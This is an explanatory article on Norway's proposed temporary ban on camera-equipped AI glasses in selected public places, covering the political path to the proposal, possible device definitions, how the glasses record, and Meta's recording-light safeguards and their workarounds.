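# Norway's proposed temporary ban on AI glasses in public places

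## What Norway has proposed, and how it came to propose it

On 5 October 2026 Norway's government announced that it would ask the Storting, the country's parliament, for a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places, such as parks, beaches, schools and gyms. AI glasses (Norwegian: *KI-briller*) are glasses with a built-in camera, microphone and AI assistant. The ban would last while an expert group advises on permanent rules. The government has yet to present a bill, and in late November it was aiming to do so in the spring of 2027.

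### The announcement of 5 October

Torgeir Micaelsen, the minister of digitalisation and public governance, made the plan public 24 days after taking the job. He said he was worried about powerful new technology with which people "risk being photographed, filmed or audio-recorded without knowing it" (Reuters, 2026, *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places*).

He gave three grounds for choosing places but no finished list, according to the Norwegian news agency NTB in Digi.no's *Regjeringen vil ha midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller på utvalgte steder* (2026). The ban could cover places where the general public gathers, such as parks and shopping centres; places for children, such as schools and playgrounds; and places where privacy matters most, such as clinics and gyms with changing rooms. Few people expect a camera in a changing room, so a ban there would mostly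 reinforce a norm that visitors already follow. The first ground is much broader, because almost any busy place would meet it, and most of the difficult cases will probably fall under it.

The ban is temporary because the government wants advice before it decides on permanent rules. The ministry's press release, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller* (2026), combines the ban with an expert group on permanent national regulation. In *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News, Micaelsen said the ban would give the authorities time to decide which devices to cover and to hold an "informed debate". NTB, Reuters and AP give no end date, so for now "temporary" seems to mean until permanent rules arrive.

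The Norwegian government wants to ban the use of AI glasses in certain places, while selling and owning them would remain legal. Private use would also stay legal, Reuters reported, as would use where nobody else risks being filmed without consent. The ministry also promised exemptions for vulnerable groups and for some socially useful purposes. Some readers of the English-language coverage may think Norway wants to outlaw the glasses altogether, since Fortune ran the same AP story as *Norway floats temporary but total ban on AI glasses* (2026), but the article itself reports that the government explicitly ruled out a total ban.

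### The glasses themselves

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with the eyewear brands Ray-Ban and Oakley to develop the glasses at the centre of the Norwegian debate. Norwegians call them smart glasses, Meta glasses or, disparagingly, *pervobriller* ("perv glasses"), according to *Meta om norsk KI-brille-forbud* (Resvoll, 2026). Wearers can take pictures and video, make phone calls, translate street signs or ask the assistant questions, according to CTV News' *Norway to crack down on use of smart glasses*. Some models can also project text or a map into the wearer's field of view.

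Ordinary opticians sell the glasses, and by the end of June 2026 one Oslo shop had stocked them for several months. *SV vil forby Meta-briller* (Nag, 2026), a report for the newspaper Klassekampen, describes the frames there as looking like any others. The small camera lenses sit where a frame normally has its screws and are visible only at close range.

In July, NTB summarised the Norwegian scepticism as two worries in ABC Nyheter's *Tung* (2026). One was that the glasses would encourage a culture of surveillance and covert filming, and the other was the privacy problems that come with a technology giant's product. A ban on use in parks and schools mainly addresses the first. It does little about what a company may do with pictures its customers take elsewhere.

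### From refusal to proposal

Micaelsen's predecessor, Karianne Tung, also from Labour, opposed the idea in early summer. On 26 June, *Vil ikke forby overvåkningsbriller* (Trong-Johansen, 2026) reported that the government would not ban the glasses. Tung said Norway's existing rules protected people well against illegal surveillance. The AI researcher Inga Strümke was more concerned and called the matter "a little dystopian".

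Four days later Kirsti Bergstø, who leads the Socialist Left Party (SV), demanded a ban. She feared mass surveillance in situations where people don't want to be filmed or overheard, according to Digi.no's *SV vil forby Meta-briller*. She was already open to exceptions for people with special needs.

Tung responded on 9 July, just after looking at a pair of Meta's glasses for the first time. *Tung sier nei til brilleforbud* (Nag, 2026) reports that she looked at them with Nag and said there would be no ban while she was in office. "We cannot ban everything we don't like," she told the paper, and ABC Nyheter and other outlets repeated the quote. Though catchy, it is a weak argument, because her opponents were complaining about harm to other people rather than a matter of taste. Her case rested on the claim that existing law was enough.

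Critics challenged that claim through the rest of the summer. On 14 July the public broadcaster NRK published an opinion piece by a lawyer. *Forby KI-brillene* (Thorsrud, 2026) argued that the glasses should be banned because they push Norway towards a surveillance society and so threaten democracy. The Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet), which enforces privacy law, bypassed the minister and asked the Storting to consider halting sales until rules were in place. In August SV began to draft its own proposal for the Storting, with an exception for glasses that count as assistive devices. In Digi.no's *SV vil forby KI-briller*, SV representative Mirell Høyer-Berntsen accused the government of having no plan except to wait for the EU, and called that "a very risky experiment".

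On 25 August Tung changed her mind about the law and called for stricter regulation of smart glasses and similar devices, though she still did not support banning them. In a statement quoted by CTV News, she said this could mean "banning features such as facial recognition of other people in public spaces", which would leave the devices' other functions legal. In the meantime she urged employers and the owners of premises to consider rules of their own. The ministry's release, *Tung vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026), opens with the same request. Two days later, in a signed piece for NRK, *Smartbriller og liknende enheter skal reguleres* (Tung, 2026), she wrote that Norway must keep the technology from contributing to a surveillance society, using much the same words as the lawyer who had wanted a ban in July.

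*Vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller*, an NTB story in Teknisk Ukeblad, reports mixed reactions. Finn Myrstad of the Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), Norway's publicly funded consumer body, was glad that the government would look at face recognition, but he called the potential for misuse enormous. Bergstø found the plan too tame. She said that face recognition was an important part of the problem, but so was hidden recording, and that the government had to be willing to consider banning the glasses themselves. Returning to Tung's line from July, she said the issue was protecting private life from a technology that had arrived faster than the rules, and had never been what people like.

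The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, had gone further than Tung at the end of August by asking municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses in their own rules. This did not strictly contradict Tung, since a school can forbid a device that national law allows, but it put local bans on the agenda across the country. Fredrikstad, a town in the south-east, introduced a temporary ban on Monday 14 September, according to Digi.no's *Senterpartiet vil innføre nasjonalt forbud mot KI-briller rundt barn* (2026). The ban applied first to schools. The town then extended it to everyone who works with children and young people, and to the children and young people themselves at the town's facilities.

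By then Norway had a new digitalisation minister. On 11 September the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, replaced three ministers (Roaldseth and Grimnes, 2026, *Støre viste frem sine nye statsråder*). There is little reason to think the glasses proposal prompted the change. Tu.no's *Flere medier* (2026) reported that morning that, according to several news organisations, Tung had asked to step down, and the climate and transport ministers were reportedly leaving at the same time. Tung's successor, Micaelsen, had also been her state secretary, a minister's political deputy, in 2024 and 2025.

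On his first day, Micaelsen told NRK that AI glasses were *en uting*, roughly a bad thing the world could do without, but he would not say that the state should ban them, according to Digi.no's *Micaelsen tar over Digitaliseringsdepartementet*. The following week he said he would consider a ban. He had reached the opposite conclusion to Tung and agreed with Nordtun, according to NTB's report in Teknisk Ukeblad, *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller*. He was open to an exemption for blind people, who need and benefit from the technology. The Norwegian Association of the Blind had lobbied on their behalf.

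It is hard to tell what moved him in those few days. Local bans were spreading. In the same week the Centre Party, a rural party that had governed with Labour until early 2025, called for an immediate national ban around children. Its justice spokesman, Bent-Joacim Bentzen, asked whether Micaelsen would have allowed someone to live-stream his own child's nappy change at nursery. Companies were acting too. The bank DNB had introduced its own restrictions because it saw no law on the matter and feared that the glasses could pick up customer information or confidential conversations. Any of this may have influenced him, as may his own dislike of the glasses, which he had voiced before most of it came to his attention.

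Tung and Micaelsen both thought the glasses threatened privacy, and both wanted an expert group. They differed on what should apply while the experts work. Tung wanted advice first, then a study and a public consultation, then perhaps new rules. Until then, each school or employer would decide for itself. Micaelsen wants the state to ban the glasses in certain places first and take the advice afterwards. This would shift the burden of waiting from people who might be filmed to people who wear the glasses. Whether that is fair depends on how serious the harm is and how much beneficial use the ban would prevent.

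### The road from announcement to law

A ministry that wants a new law in Norway writes a draft and normally sends it out for public consultation (*høring*). Public agencies, organisations, companies and private citizens can comment, usually for three months and as a rule for at least six weeks. The ministry revises the draft, and the government presents it to the Storting as a bill. A committee examines the bill and makes a recommendation. The full chamber votes on it twice, at least three days apart, and the King then formally assents to it in the Council of State. The law takes effect on a date set in its text or later by the government.

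Micaelsen's ministry has followed this route before with technology. In March 2025, Tung said in the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) that she would circulate a draft AI act for comment before that summer. Long gaps between an announcement and a bill are also normal. In April 2026, ministers gave themselves until the end of the year to submit a bill on an age limit for social media, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norwegian Social Media age restrictions Law on Track to Be Introduced* (2026).

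On 5 October the government promised to return to the Storting with a bill on AI glasses as quickly as possible. On 23 November, NTB reported in Digi.no's *Universiteter jobber med forbud mot KI-briller* (2026) that the government aimed to put a draft law before the Storting in the spring of 2027. No newer target had appeared by early December. An ordinary three-month consultation would fit that schedule only if the draft goes out around the turn of the year or soon after. The Storting also breaks for the summer in June, so a bill that arrives late in the spring may have to wait until the autumn for its vote. The ban would then miss the 2027 bathing season, even though the beach is the standard example of where it would apply.

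The government was still appointing the expert group on 5 October, and the NTB, Reuters and AP reports from that day name neither members nor a deadline. Accounts of the group's task have varied. In August Tung wanted it to find ways of regulating smart glasses and other everyday items with cameras, such as earbuds and caps. In mid-September Digi.no described a narrower task, advising on the use of the glasses around children and young people. By October, according to Reuters, the subject was permanent national regulation of body-worn technology. The term covers any device worn on the body that can film, record sound or run AI. If that version stands, the group's subject will be much broader than the temporary ban's may turn out to be.

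The university NTNU in Trondheim has not waited for the group or the bill, and has drafted guidelines that would forbid all use of smart glasses, as well as hidden recording with any body-worn device. Digi.no reported that students who broke the rule would face exclusion from campus and employees would face disciplinary measures. NTNU's director, Bjørn Haugstad, stressed that the university had not adopted the draft. Meta has also started to argue its case in Norway. At a panel with Norwegian journalists on 19 November, its product chief for wearable devices was "not particularly thrilled" about the proposed ban, in the words of Resvoll's headline, and hoped the government would consider users who get great value from the glasses.

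### The votes in the Storting

Labour governs alone as a minority government. It won 53 of the Storting's 169 seats in the September 2025 election, and a bill needs 85 votes to pass if every member votes. The government therefore needs 32 votes from other parties, which can ask for changes in return for their support.

Two of Labour's possible partners have taken clear positions. SV, with 9 seats, wants to go further than the government. It has called for a ban on the glasses themselves, with exceptions for people who need them as an aid, and for a halt to sales until rules are in place. The Centre Party, also with 9 seats, has focused on children. Both could presumably vote for a ban on use in selected places, SV as a first step and the Centre Party because those places include schools and nurseries. But their votes would bring Labour to only 71 seats.

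The remaining 14 votes could come from the Red Party (9 seats) and the Greens (8) together. The bill would then have 88 votes and would fail if any of the four smaller parties dropped out. Labour and the Progress Party (47 seats) could pass it on their own. Labour and the Conservatives (24 seats) would also need any one of the four smaller parties. In October, Digi.no reported that several parties had called for a temporary ban, but it named only SV and the Centre Party. A majority looks within reach, but the parties on record in support do not yet have enough seats. Relying on SV would also bring pressure to make the bill stricter, while relying on the right might well bring pressure to loosen it.

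### What is decided and what is open

The government has committed itself to the following, though the Storting can still change any of it:

- a temporary ban on use in selected places, with private use still legal
- some exemptions, for vulnerable groups and for limited uses that benefit society
- an expert group to advise on permanent rules

Still open are:

- the devices, where the ministry is weighing glasses with camera and sound recording, glasses with camera and AI functions, or other body-worn technology as well
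- the final list of places, including whether universities and colleges belong on it
- who exactly is exempt, and how a wearer would show it
- the penalty, and who would enforce the ban
- the dates on which the ban would start and end

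## Which devices count as AI glasses

The ban needs a definition that a lifeguard or museum guard can apply to glasses someone is wearing. Products range from sunglasses with loudspeakers to frames with a colour screen in the lens, and makers change what the glasses can do through software updates. The government has named three possible definitions but has not chosen one. Several devices would be banned under some of these definitions but not others.

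### How a pair works

Suppose a visitor to the Vigeland Park in Oslo looks at a statue through a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses and asks who made it. The frame holds a camera, several microphones, a chip, a battery and small loudspeakers near the ears. An answer takes five steps:

1. The microphones pick up the wake phrase, "Hey Meta". Software on the glasses checks for this phrase all the time the pair is on, unless the wearer has turned voice control off.
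2. The camera takes a picture, because the question concerns something in view. Anyone standing near the statue may be in it.
3. The glasses pass the question and the picture to an app on the visitor's phone over a short-range wireless link.
4. The app sends both over the internet to Meta's servers, where an AI model works out an answer.
5. The answer comes back through the phone, and the loudspeakers play it as speech.

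The glasses depend on a phone. Even Meta's most expensive pair, which has its own screen, has to connect to one, according to Thurrott's *Meta Announces New Ray-Ban Display AI Glasses With Neural Band*.

The glasses can take photos and video without an AI model processing them. The wearer presses a button on the frame for a photo or holds it down for video, and the file stays in the glasses' memory until the app copies it to the phone. In June, Meta introduced a "dynamic photo" function that automatically takes several frames with one press (Meta, 2026).

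To press the button, the wearer has to put a hand to the temple, which an alert bystander might notice. The model with the screen comes with a wristband that reads the electrical signals of the wearer's muscles, so the wearer can control the glasses with small hand movements, "without having to touch your glasses or take out your phone", according to Meta. Thurrott says wearers can take and share photos this way.

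Some functions run continuously once the wearer has started them, such as the "live AI" and live translation that Meta advertises for the second generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. In a live AI session, the camera keeps sending the assistant what the wearer sees, so the wearer can ask several questions without repeating the wake phrase. In live translation, the microphones pick up the other person's speech throughout the conversation. Translation can work without an internet connection if the wearer has downloaded the language, so AI functions don't always send sound to a company's servers.

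Live streaming spreads footage the furthest. Wearers can stream what they see live on social media, as Digi.no reported in August. The video goes from the glasses to the phone and then to the platform. If a bather notices the camera after a minute and asks the wearer to delete the clip, strangers may already have watched that minute.

### What is on sale

Android Central's *Meta has over 100 different AI glasses styles* shows how large the range had become by September 2026. The styles differ mostly in frame and colour. Their hardware varies less, and the models that matter for a definition fall into a few groups.

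Most of the Norwegian debate concerns the ordinary Ray-Ban Meta, made by Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. The second generation went on sale in September 2025 at $379 in the United States and 419 euros in Europe, with a 12-megapixel camera, 3K video and up to eight hours of battery life, according to Optical Prism's *The two companies continue to grow their wearables lineup*. The third generation followed a year later at $449. It keeps the camera but has six microphones, a slimmer frame and up to nine hours of battery life, according to Gangwar's *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet* (2026).

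Cheaper pairs have arrived at the same time. In June 2026 Meta introduced glasses under its own name, starting at $299. In September it announced a $249 version called Adventurer, with sales starting on 23 October. Norwegian shop prices will differ, but falling prices may make the glasses common by the time a law arrives, which may not be until 2027.

Meta's range includes two other camera models. The Oakley Meta Vanguard, at $499, is for sport. It has a wide-angle camera and works with the training services Garmin and Strava, according to Particle News. The Meta Ray-Ban Display costs $799 and shows a small colour image in the right lens. Road to VR's *Meta Unveils Ray-Ban Smart Glasses with Display, Launching for $800 This Month* lists five microphones and the same 12-megapixel resolution. Meta planned to launch the Display in Canada, France, Italy and the UK in early 2026, but not in Norway.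 A ban on use would still apply to a French tourist wearing a pair in an Oslo museum, so the definition has to cover products that Norwegian shops don't stock.

In September Meta also launched a pair without a camera. *Meta announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first smart glasses without a camera* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as one way around the trouble over secret recording. The audio pair weighs 43 grams, compared with 51.5 to 53.8 grams for the models with a camera, according to *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* (Gangwar, 2026). That difference isn't visible, so a guard would have to come close enough to look for the lens to tell which kind a visitor was wearing.

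Few sales figures are available for AI glasses. In September 2025 Meta said it had sold "millions of units" of its Ray-Ban Meta glasses since launch, but this rough worldwide figure gives little indication of how many people wear them in Norway. Norwegians can easily buy AI glasses from opticians, often with their own prescription in the lenses. The day after the government announced its plan, the Consumer Council asked the country's optician chains to stop selling AI glasses until the authorities had settled whether they would be legal, according to Digi.no's *Forbrukerrådet ber kjedene stanse salget av KI-briller* (2026).

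### The three definitions

The government said on 5 October that it would examine three possible scopes for the ban, as *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places* reported:

- glasses with a camera and sound recording
- glasses with a camera and AI functions
- also other body-worn technology with a camera, sound recording and/or AI

The camera-and-sound definition doesn't depend on AI, so it covers much older and simpler products as well as every Meta model with a camera. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sold camera sunglasses in 2016 that filmed short clips and had no assistant. Online shops have long sold cheap "spy glasses" that do the same. But if the law requires both a camera and sound recording, it would not cover glasses that film silently, even though they could still invade someone's privacy in a place like a changing room.

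The camera-and-AI definition covers nearly the same products in an optician's shop today as a camera-only one, because Meta's camera glasses come with the assistant. It leaves out Snap's old sunglasses and the spy glasses. Makers could also avoid it by selling the frame as a plain camera and putting the assistant in the phone app. The wearer would notice little difference, since most of the AI work already happens outside the frame.

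The wide definition adds other wearable devices. How many it covers depends on whether the bill replaces "and/or" with "and" or "or". If any one of the three features is enough, the ban would cover most wireless earbuds and many smartwatches, which have microphones and can record. It would also cover many modern hearing aids, which use machine learning to separate speech from noise. On a beach, such a ban would affect a large share of visitors. If a device must have all three features, the wide definition would add only a few products, such as a cap or a pair of earbuds with a camera and an assistant. The choice between "and" and "or" may matter more than the choice between the two narrower definitions.

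The table applies the three definitions to seven hard cases. It reads the wide one in its broad sense, where one feature is enough.

| Device | Camera and sound | Camera and AI | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera glasses with no AI | Covered, if they record sound | Not covered | Covered |
| Display glasses with no camera | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if they have AI or record sound |
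| Audio-only glasses | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Earbuds with cameras | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Phone filming from a breast pocket | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear: is a phone in a pocket "worn"? |
| Action camera on a helmet | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Prescription AI glasses, switched off | Depends on whether wearing them is "use" | Depends on whether wearing them is "use" | Depends on whether wearing them is "use" |

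Among the devices in the table, the two narrow definitions differ only on camera glasses without AI, so the government's main choice is whether to limit the ban to glasses or include other devices.

There is a decent case for limiting the ban to glasses. They point wherever the wearer looks, they sit at eye level, and people expect to see them on a face. The limit is also easy to explain to the public, but it produces some odd results. If two cyclists ride through a park covered by the ban, one with an action camera on the helmet and the other wearing the Oakley sports glasses, both may record much the same film of the same families, but only the one wearing the glasses breaks the rule. The best defence of that outcome is that the families could see the helmet camera, which implies that the ban should target secret filming. A definition based on secrecy, however, would look quite different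 from any of the three.

A phone in a breast pocket is harder still to classify. It has a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant, and it can film a whole room with its lens just above the edge of the pocket. If "body-worn" includes it, the wide definition also restricts phones, which no minister has proposed. If the law leaves phones out, anyone determined to film in secret can use a phone instead, and probably already owns one. A chest strap would make the same phone a worn device rather than a carried one. Meta's new Muse Charm, which Gangwar describes as a device for using the company's assistant on the go, raises a similar problem. Its classification might depend on whether the owner has clipped it to a jacket or put it in a bag.

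The ministry itself has raised the issue of earbuds and caps with cameras. In an August statement quoted by CTV News, Tung described "a clear trend" of makers combining AI with cameras and microphones in such everyday items. A ban on glasses alone could therefore be out of date before the expert group has finished. But the ban is supposed to be temporary, and the group's task already includes body-worn technology in general. Failing to cover new devices such as earbuds would matter less in a temporary ban than in a permanent law.

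### Is AI the right test?

The minister, Micaelsen, gave covert recording as the reason for the proposed ban, which a camera can do without AI, although the ban's name suggests that the objection is to AI. If covert filming is the harm, the ban should cover Snap's 2016 sunglasses as much as this year's Ray-Bans, but a definition that requires AI would exclude Snap's.

AI is also hard to define and to observe. The EU's AI Act describes an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A chatbot clearly fits, and software that removes wind noise from a video might too, depending on how the maker built it. A guard can check a frame for a lens but cannot see whether the glasses use a language model.

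Software changes make this worse. The assistant in Meta's glasses runs on a model called Muse Spark, which in June was available on the Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses only in the US and Canada, according to Meta. Two identical frames could therefore have different AI functions in Toronto and in Oslo. An update can also add a function to glasses someone already owns, and the wearer can turn functions off in the app. This leaves open whether the law should consider what a pair could do or what it is set to do at the time. A rule based on whether the frame contains a camera would avoid this question.

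The rise of AI assistants is a good explanation of why the government is acting now, but it is a poor reason to make AI a condition of the ban, since a person filmed by glasses without an assistant has the same complaint. People used to take out a camera when they wanted a picture and then put it away. An assistant that translates signs and answers questions gives them a reason to wear a camera all day, including when they enter a school or a clinic. In September Micaelsen told NRK that he was very worried about body-worn technology in combination with AI, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. On a generous reading, he meant that the combination brings cameras into places where people had rarely worn them.

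### Is a camera the right test?

If the harm lies in what software can work out about people, a microphone may be enough for glasses to count. For example, someone in audio-only glasses could sit two metres from a patient who is talking to a receptionist at a doctor's office and, with suitable software, leave with a written transcript or summary of the conversation. Both narrow definitions would permit these glasses, which have no camera.

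Norwegian employers' concerns about AI glasses extend beyond cameras. The bank DNB's concern about confidential conversations, for example, applies to microphones as much as cameras. Sissel Rinde, the information director at the energy company Equinor, said that such glasses pose risks to information security and the working environment, Digi.no reported. A rule that covered only glasses with cameras would leave much of this concern unaddressed.

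Sound processing can also be harmless or helpful. Conversation Focus, a function for Meta's glasses, amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to through the loudspeakers, so that it is easier to hear in noisy places such as cafés. Optical Prism listed parks among the places where it should help. The microphones and software are analysing another person's speech in a public place, which is close to what a strict rule on AI listening would forbid. Yet hardly anyone would object to a neighbour using it to follow a conversation. A definition based on analysis would have to distinguish this use from the transcript in the waiting room, even though the two devices may look alike.

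Finn Myrstad of the Consumer Council made the opposite point in August, warning that a ban on face recognition would not stop wearers from filming people covertly. Both points are correct, since a rule against analysis would still allow plain filming and one against cameras would not cover listening software.

For a short-term ban in places such as beaches and changing rooms, the camera looks like the better test. It covers most of the minister's stated concerns, and a person can check for it, though only at close range. The government could ban all glasses that can film, whether or not they record sound or have AI, which is a slightly wider rule than the camera-and-sound definition. But Micaelsen named audio recording in the same sentence as filming, and dealing with it fully would mean banning audio-only glasses too. There would then be a strong case for including earbuds, watches and phones.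 The government will probably have to accept either a ban that only partly deals with audio recording or one much wider than it announced.

### Wearing, switching on or recording

Even a complete list of devices would not settle what people are forbidden to do with them. The government speaks of banning "use", which can mean at least three things: wearing the glasses, having them switched on, or recording with them.

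A ban on wearing AI glasses is the simplest rule to apply, because a guard who recognises the glasses does not have to prove what they were doing. It is also the bluntest, because it treats a pair with a flat battery the same as a pair that is filming. Meta has designed some of its frames for people who need prescription lenses, and it describes its two Optics styles as "built to be an everyday part of your life", so some wearers may own no other pair. At the entrance to a swimming pool, they would have to go in with poor eyesight, get another pair or turn back, even if the camera was off. Whether people who need the glasses to see should be exempt is a separate question, but a ban on wearing makes the problem much larger.

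A ban on switching the glasses on would spare that swimmer. Ray-Ban Meta glasses are easy to turn off with a small power switch on the inside of the frame, but the switch is hidden while the glasses are worn, so other people can't easily check whether they are off. The recording light is meant to show only that the camera is working, and a pair can be on for hours without filming. Lawmakers would also need to decide whether standby counts as on, since a pair waiting for its wake phrase has live microphones but may be keeping nothing they pick up.

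A ban on recording would target the harm most directly. The EU's central data protection body also focuses on recording and thinks AI glasses should give a clear warning before they film their surroundings, according to Digi.no's *Smartbriller bør gjøre opptaket åpenbart* (2026). This approach would allow the glasses in public but regulate filming.

The choice between banning people from wearing AI glasses and banning them from recording others without consent matters to a Norwegian school for elite athletes. Its students use smart glasses to improve their technique, according to *Vil ha forbod mot smartbriller* (Mosajeva and Bækkelien, 2026), which NRK published the day after the announcement. Schools are on the government's list of places the ban might cover, so a ban on wearing would end the practice unless the school got an exemption. A ban on recording without consent would let it continue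 if everyone filmed had agreed. The government has promised that use will remain legal where nobody else risks being filmed without consent. Keeping that promise would mean focusing the law on recording rather than wearing.

Recording also needs a careful definition. It usually means making something that can be played back later. In the Vigeland Park example, the glasses send a picture of the statue to a server and speak the answer, and the wearer may never see a photo. A live stream can reach thousands of viewers without leaving a file on the wearer's phone. A ban on stored recordings alone could miss some of the uses that people fear most. The law could instead forbid capturing images or sound of other people in order to store, send or analyse them. This would cover the live stream, but also the harmless amplifier in the café, which would need an exception.

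The government could also set different rules for different devices, as NTNU's draft guidelines already do. A national law on this model would ban all use of AI glasses, which people can't easily tell from ordinary glasses. It would ban only secret recording with earbuds, watches and helmet cameras, and people could still wear hearing aids. A swimmer wearing switched-off prescription AI glasses would still break the law, unless it defined "use" as more than wearing them.

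## Being recorded without knowing it

On 5 October, Micaelsen warned that AI glasses can photograph, film or record people without their knowledge. ABC News gave the examples of a trip to the park, a day at the beach and a workout at the gym. People recorded this way may never find out. Suppose a stranger wearing AI glasses films a woman at Huk, a beach in Oslo, and she goes home without noticing. Some people would say she is harmed only if somebody later misuses the clip. Others would say the stranger has already wronged her, because she would have objected and he took away her chance to do so. The proposed ban makes most sense on the second view, because it would apply whether or not the clip ever left his phone.

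### Not noticing, not consenting and being published

Critics of the glasses often combine three complaints: that bystanders don't notice the camera, that they haven't agreed to be filmed, and that the footage ends up online. Each of these can happen without the others. Pedestrians on Karl Johans gate, Oslo's main street, can easily see a television crew, but the crew doesn't ask each of them for consent. A grandmother may not notice that her grandson is filming her birthday through his glasses, though she would gladly have agreed. A couple may agree to pose for a photographer and months later find the picture in an advertisement.

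Noticing a camera matters partly because someone who sees it and carries on has arguably consented to being recorded. Fortune (2026) describes that consent as much harder to assume when the camera is in inconspicuous glasses. But people can notice a camera and still object to it. 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* describes Instagram clips in which women repeatedly tell the man recording them to stop. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED*, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, wrote in June that technical notification devices "have only a limited range and therefore appear insufficient", and that wearers must obtain consent where appropriate.

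Publishing the videos does the most visible damage. According to Macquarie University's *Meta is flooding the market with Kylie Jenner's AI glasses*, a woman in London told the BBC that a man secretly filmed her with smart glasses, posted a video that drew 40,000 views, and later asked for payment to take it down. 404 Media recounts a BBC report about a woman whose phone number appeared online with the video of her. Callers harassed her for weeks, and men came to her workplace to repeat lines from the clip. A phone video could have led to the same calls, so these cases support regulating platforms at least as much as regulating glasses. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has promised to take such videos down, but almost a month later 404 Media still easily found pages of them.

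Micaelsen's wording covers only the first complaint, that people don't notice they are being recorded. A brighter warning light would help with that but do little about consent or publication. A ban on use would address all three complaints where it applied, if people obeyed it. That may be why it appeals to critics who disagree about what is wrong with the glasses.

### How filming with glasses differs from filming with a phone

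Meta compares its glasses to phones. On its website, in Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair*, the company advises wearers not to film anything with their glasses that they wouldn't film with their phone. If the two are alike, a rule that singles out glasses is arbitrary. The case for treating them differently rests on four claims:

1. A person who films with a phone normally has to hold it up, and people nearby can see that.
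2. A person who films with glasses gives no comparable sign.
3. The recording light doesn't make up for the missing sign.
4. People nearby therefore lose the chance to object, turn away or leave.

People can usually tell when someone is filming them with a phone, but not always. It is obvious when the phone is held at arm's length and pointed at a stranger. On a crowded Oslo tram, however, a dozen passengers may be holding phones at chest height, apparently reading the news, and any of them could be filming the person opposite.

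The claim about glasses is better supported. The touches and spoken commands that start a recording are easy to miss. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of wearers and bystanders, also links these subtle controls to bystanders' fears, since they may assume that the glasses are always recording. Without a clear sign that the camera is on, some people don't realise they are being filmed, while others worry when the camera is off. This affects wearers too. Someone with prescription lenses may offend people at a café without having filmed anybody, or even realising that the glasses bother people.

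Smart glasses make covert filming easier, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, though it accepts the usual reply that such filming is nothing new. Schenck (2026), in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*, points out that everyone already carries a phone that can record secretly. But a phone in a breast pocket films whatever the owner's chest is facing, and the owner can't see the picture. A camera hidden in a button films better, but it has few innocent uses, so anyone caught with one has to explain why. Glasses give a steady view at eye level during a conversation, and the wearer has a good reason to have them on.

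An example from Los Angeles supports this, though it involves only one man. Columbia Journalism Review's *Always On* (2026) followed Jonathan Choe, a news influencer who used a phone and a drone camera while driving around the suburbs. As he approached Skid Row, the centre of the city's homeless population, he still had both with him but switched to Ray-Ban Metas so that he could record without people noticing. "The key is to just observe and blend into the woodwork," he said.

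The reply is still a valid objection to a ban, which would mainly prevent casual filming by people who wouldn't bother to hide a phone in a towel but would press a button on glasses they are already wearing. Nobody seems to know how much covert filming is done by these people and how much by those who would hide a phone.

### How the recording light works

Every pair of Meta's AI glasses with a camera has a white light on the front, called the capture LED. Meta (2026) explained in a July FAQ that the light blinks briefly for a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video, and that the wearer can't switch it off. The company says it tested the light's brightness to make sure people could see it in daytime, but it gave no results. It also pointed out that phones and action cameras have no such light.

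The wearer hears a shutter click, but Meta decided against a louder one because it thinks making the click audible at a distance is impractical. That reason is not very convincing, since phones sold in Japan have made an audible shutter sound for more than two decades as a warning against secret photography. A click that carries three metres would reach the person in the next seat, though not everyone in the picture.

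Meta says the light blinks when the wearer captures something "for your gallery", meaning a photo or video to keep. It doesn't promise a blink when the glasses take a picture to answer a question, such as the one about the statue in the Vigeland Park, so bystanders can't assume that the camera is idle when the light is off. According to Meta, the software blurs faces and number plates in these pictures and doesn't save them to the gallery.

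Audio is a larger gap because the light warns people about photos and video, but Meta describes no outward signal for audio recording, which Micaelsen's complaint also included. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, noted that Meta's July answers did not address how the company handles audio from the microphones.

### Covering the light, and the update of 27 August

A laptop's camera light mostly protects its owner against a remote attacker, as Pixel Envy's *Perhaps Meta Should Not Have Spent Decades Being Creepy* observes, but the light on a pair of glasses has to protect strangers from the owner, who has the device in hand and plenty of time to alter it.

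Owners of AI glasses have been hiding or altering the recording light since early on. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about such devices, found a user who noted that covering the light did not stop the recording. From the second generation of its glasses, Meta made the camera stop working if it detected something blocking the light. Some owners then began breaking the light itself. 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* reported on a hobbyist who did this for a fee and had a growing list of customers around the United States. On 7 July 2026 Meta announced an update that disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has damaged or destroyed the light.

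Wearers could still get around the light more simply by covering it after they started filming, because the glasses checked it only when a recording began. Since Meta's update of 27 August, the camera stops if the light is covered during a recording. The fix works, according to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*. Kuo (2026), in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*, explains that the glasses must now keep checking for as long as they film, which uses power. The time between checks also determines how much footage a wearer can still collect before the camera cuts out. Meta has not published that interval or said whether all its models behave the same way.

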